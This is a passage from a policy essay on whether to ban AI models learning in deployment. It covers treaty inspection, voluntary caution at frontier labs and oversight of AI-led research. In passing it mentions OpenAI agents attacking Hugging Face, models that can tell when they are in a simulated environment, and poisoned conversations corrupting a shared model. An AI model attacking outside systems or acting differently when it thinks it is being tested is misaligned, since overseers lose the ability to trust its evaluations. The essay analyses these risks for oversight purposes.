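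A rule against models learning in deployment could also make a treaty like MIRI's easier to enforce, if one ever existed. Inspectors would need to tell chips running a model from chips training one. The treaty's drafters suggest slowing the connections between chips and rerunning some of a data centre's declared work elsewhere to check that the operator told the truth. Frozen weights make both measures simpler. If a model updates itself as it answers, training is part of normal service, and an inspector who wanted to rerun a conversation would need the exact weights from that moment.

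A ban would have drawbacks, however. A hospital might want a model that keeps learning from its own scans, and a law firm might want an adapter that learns its drafting style overnight. Such adapters endanger few people outside the organisation, and a ban that required somebody to examine every version would make them too expensive for most customers. A sensible rule would probably concentrate on shared updates, where a single poisoned conversation could affect everyone, and exempt adapters that serve one customer. None of the three proposals makes this distinction. ControlAI's comes closest, because the regulator would automatically license a modified version of an approved model if its capabilities had not grown significantly. That would suit a small adapter, but it would also let through a long series of small shared updates.

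The treaty would do more to discourage research on live learning than live learning itself. A company could run small updates without telling anyone, while Google's work on Nested Learning, which aims to make models forget less, would probably count as an improvement in the methods for creating frontier models. If the main obstacle now is a missing technique, the treaty's provisions on research matter more than its limits on training runs.

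### How long voluntary caution lasts

The case for a binding rule rests heavily on the chance that companies will change their minds. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of deployed models frozen, but neither appears to have promised this, so either could stop without breaking a commitment.

Companies can abandon even written promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer adopted this condition, it would hold back at most one company at a time, because only one can be significantly ahead of all the others. It would hold back none in a close race, which is roughly when a pause would matter most.

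The pledge concerned the development of new and more dangerous models, so it is only indirect evidence about live learning. But if a rival's assistant learned from its customers every night and was visibly better for it, Anthropic would face the same pressure and have to weigh its worries against lost sales. Conitzer analyses the decision to begin recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and argues that nobody has clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Companies will therefore be deciding under competition without agreeing on what they are risking. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly argues that the first company to automate research with AI could gain a decisive advantage, and so has a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

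Caution has also increased since February. OpenAI now cuts frontier models off from the live internet during research, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This makes training harder because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and has to train them without live access, presumably on stored pages or simulated sites.

But OpenAI took this step only after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That suggests a company will make real sacrifices after something has gone wrong, but it is less clear that it would do so beforehand. OpenAI also has a reason to relax the isolation later. Models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment, as Cursor's Federico Cassano pointed out, and if isolated training produces agents that do well on imitation websites but badly on real ones, OpenAI will want to reconnect them. The isolation also doesn't prevent a model from helping to design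 its successor, since most of that work happens on the company's own computers.

Anthropic, too, became stricter in some ways. In November, Amodei announced that a model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before it can work on later models. This is a voluntary limit on AI-led research inside the company, so company caution does cover some internal work. The limit is mild, because older models can go on leading projects during those two weeks and the new one can join them on the fifteenth day. Anthropic could also withdraw the rule, as it withdrew the pause.

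Other companies never adopted this caution. Cursor is the clearest example, and investors are backing start-ups such as Engram that train models on how their customers work. These companies don't need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic because they can start from a model that anyone can download.

They may not need much hardware either. The draft treaty would let owners keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At full capacity, 16 of these chips would take about 73 days to reach the banned amount of further training, and a firm that fine-tuned a small model for its customers would never get near it. The frontier developers' caution is therefore weak evidence about whether live learning will spread. If it does, it will probably start with coding tools and private company models, as it already has, and the frontier developers will then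 have both evidence that it works and a commercial reason to copy it.

AI-led research is the strongest reason to doubt that a ban on live learning would meet the aims of these proposals. Anthropic could permanently freeze every released version of Claude while Claude did most of the work on the next one. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British institutes that test AI models examined them only before public release and had no mechanism for tracking the models that companies used internally. The researchers suggested continuous testing of internal models and regular interviews with technical staff, so that governments would not have to rely on a company's public statements to learn about a sudden acceleration.

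Governments could require every frontier developer to report how much of its research is led by AI systems, as Anthropic already does voluntarily, and have someone other than the company's own models check the figure. This would avoid the hardest part of ControlAI's rule, which is deciding which contributions are "major".
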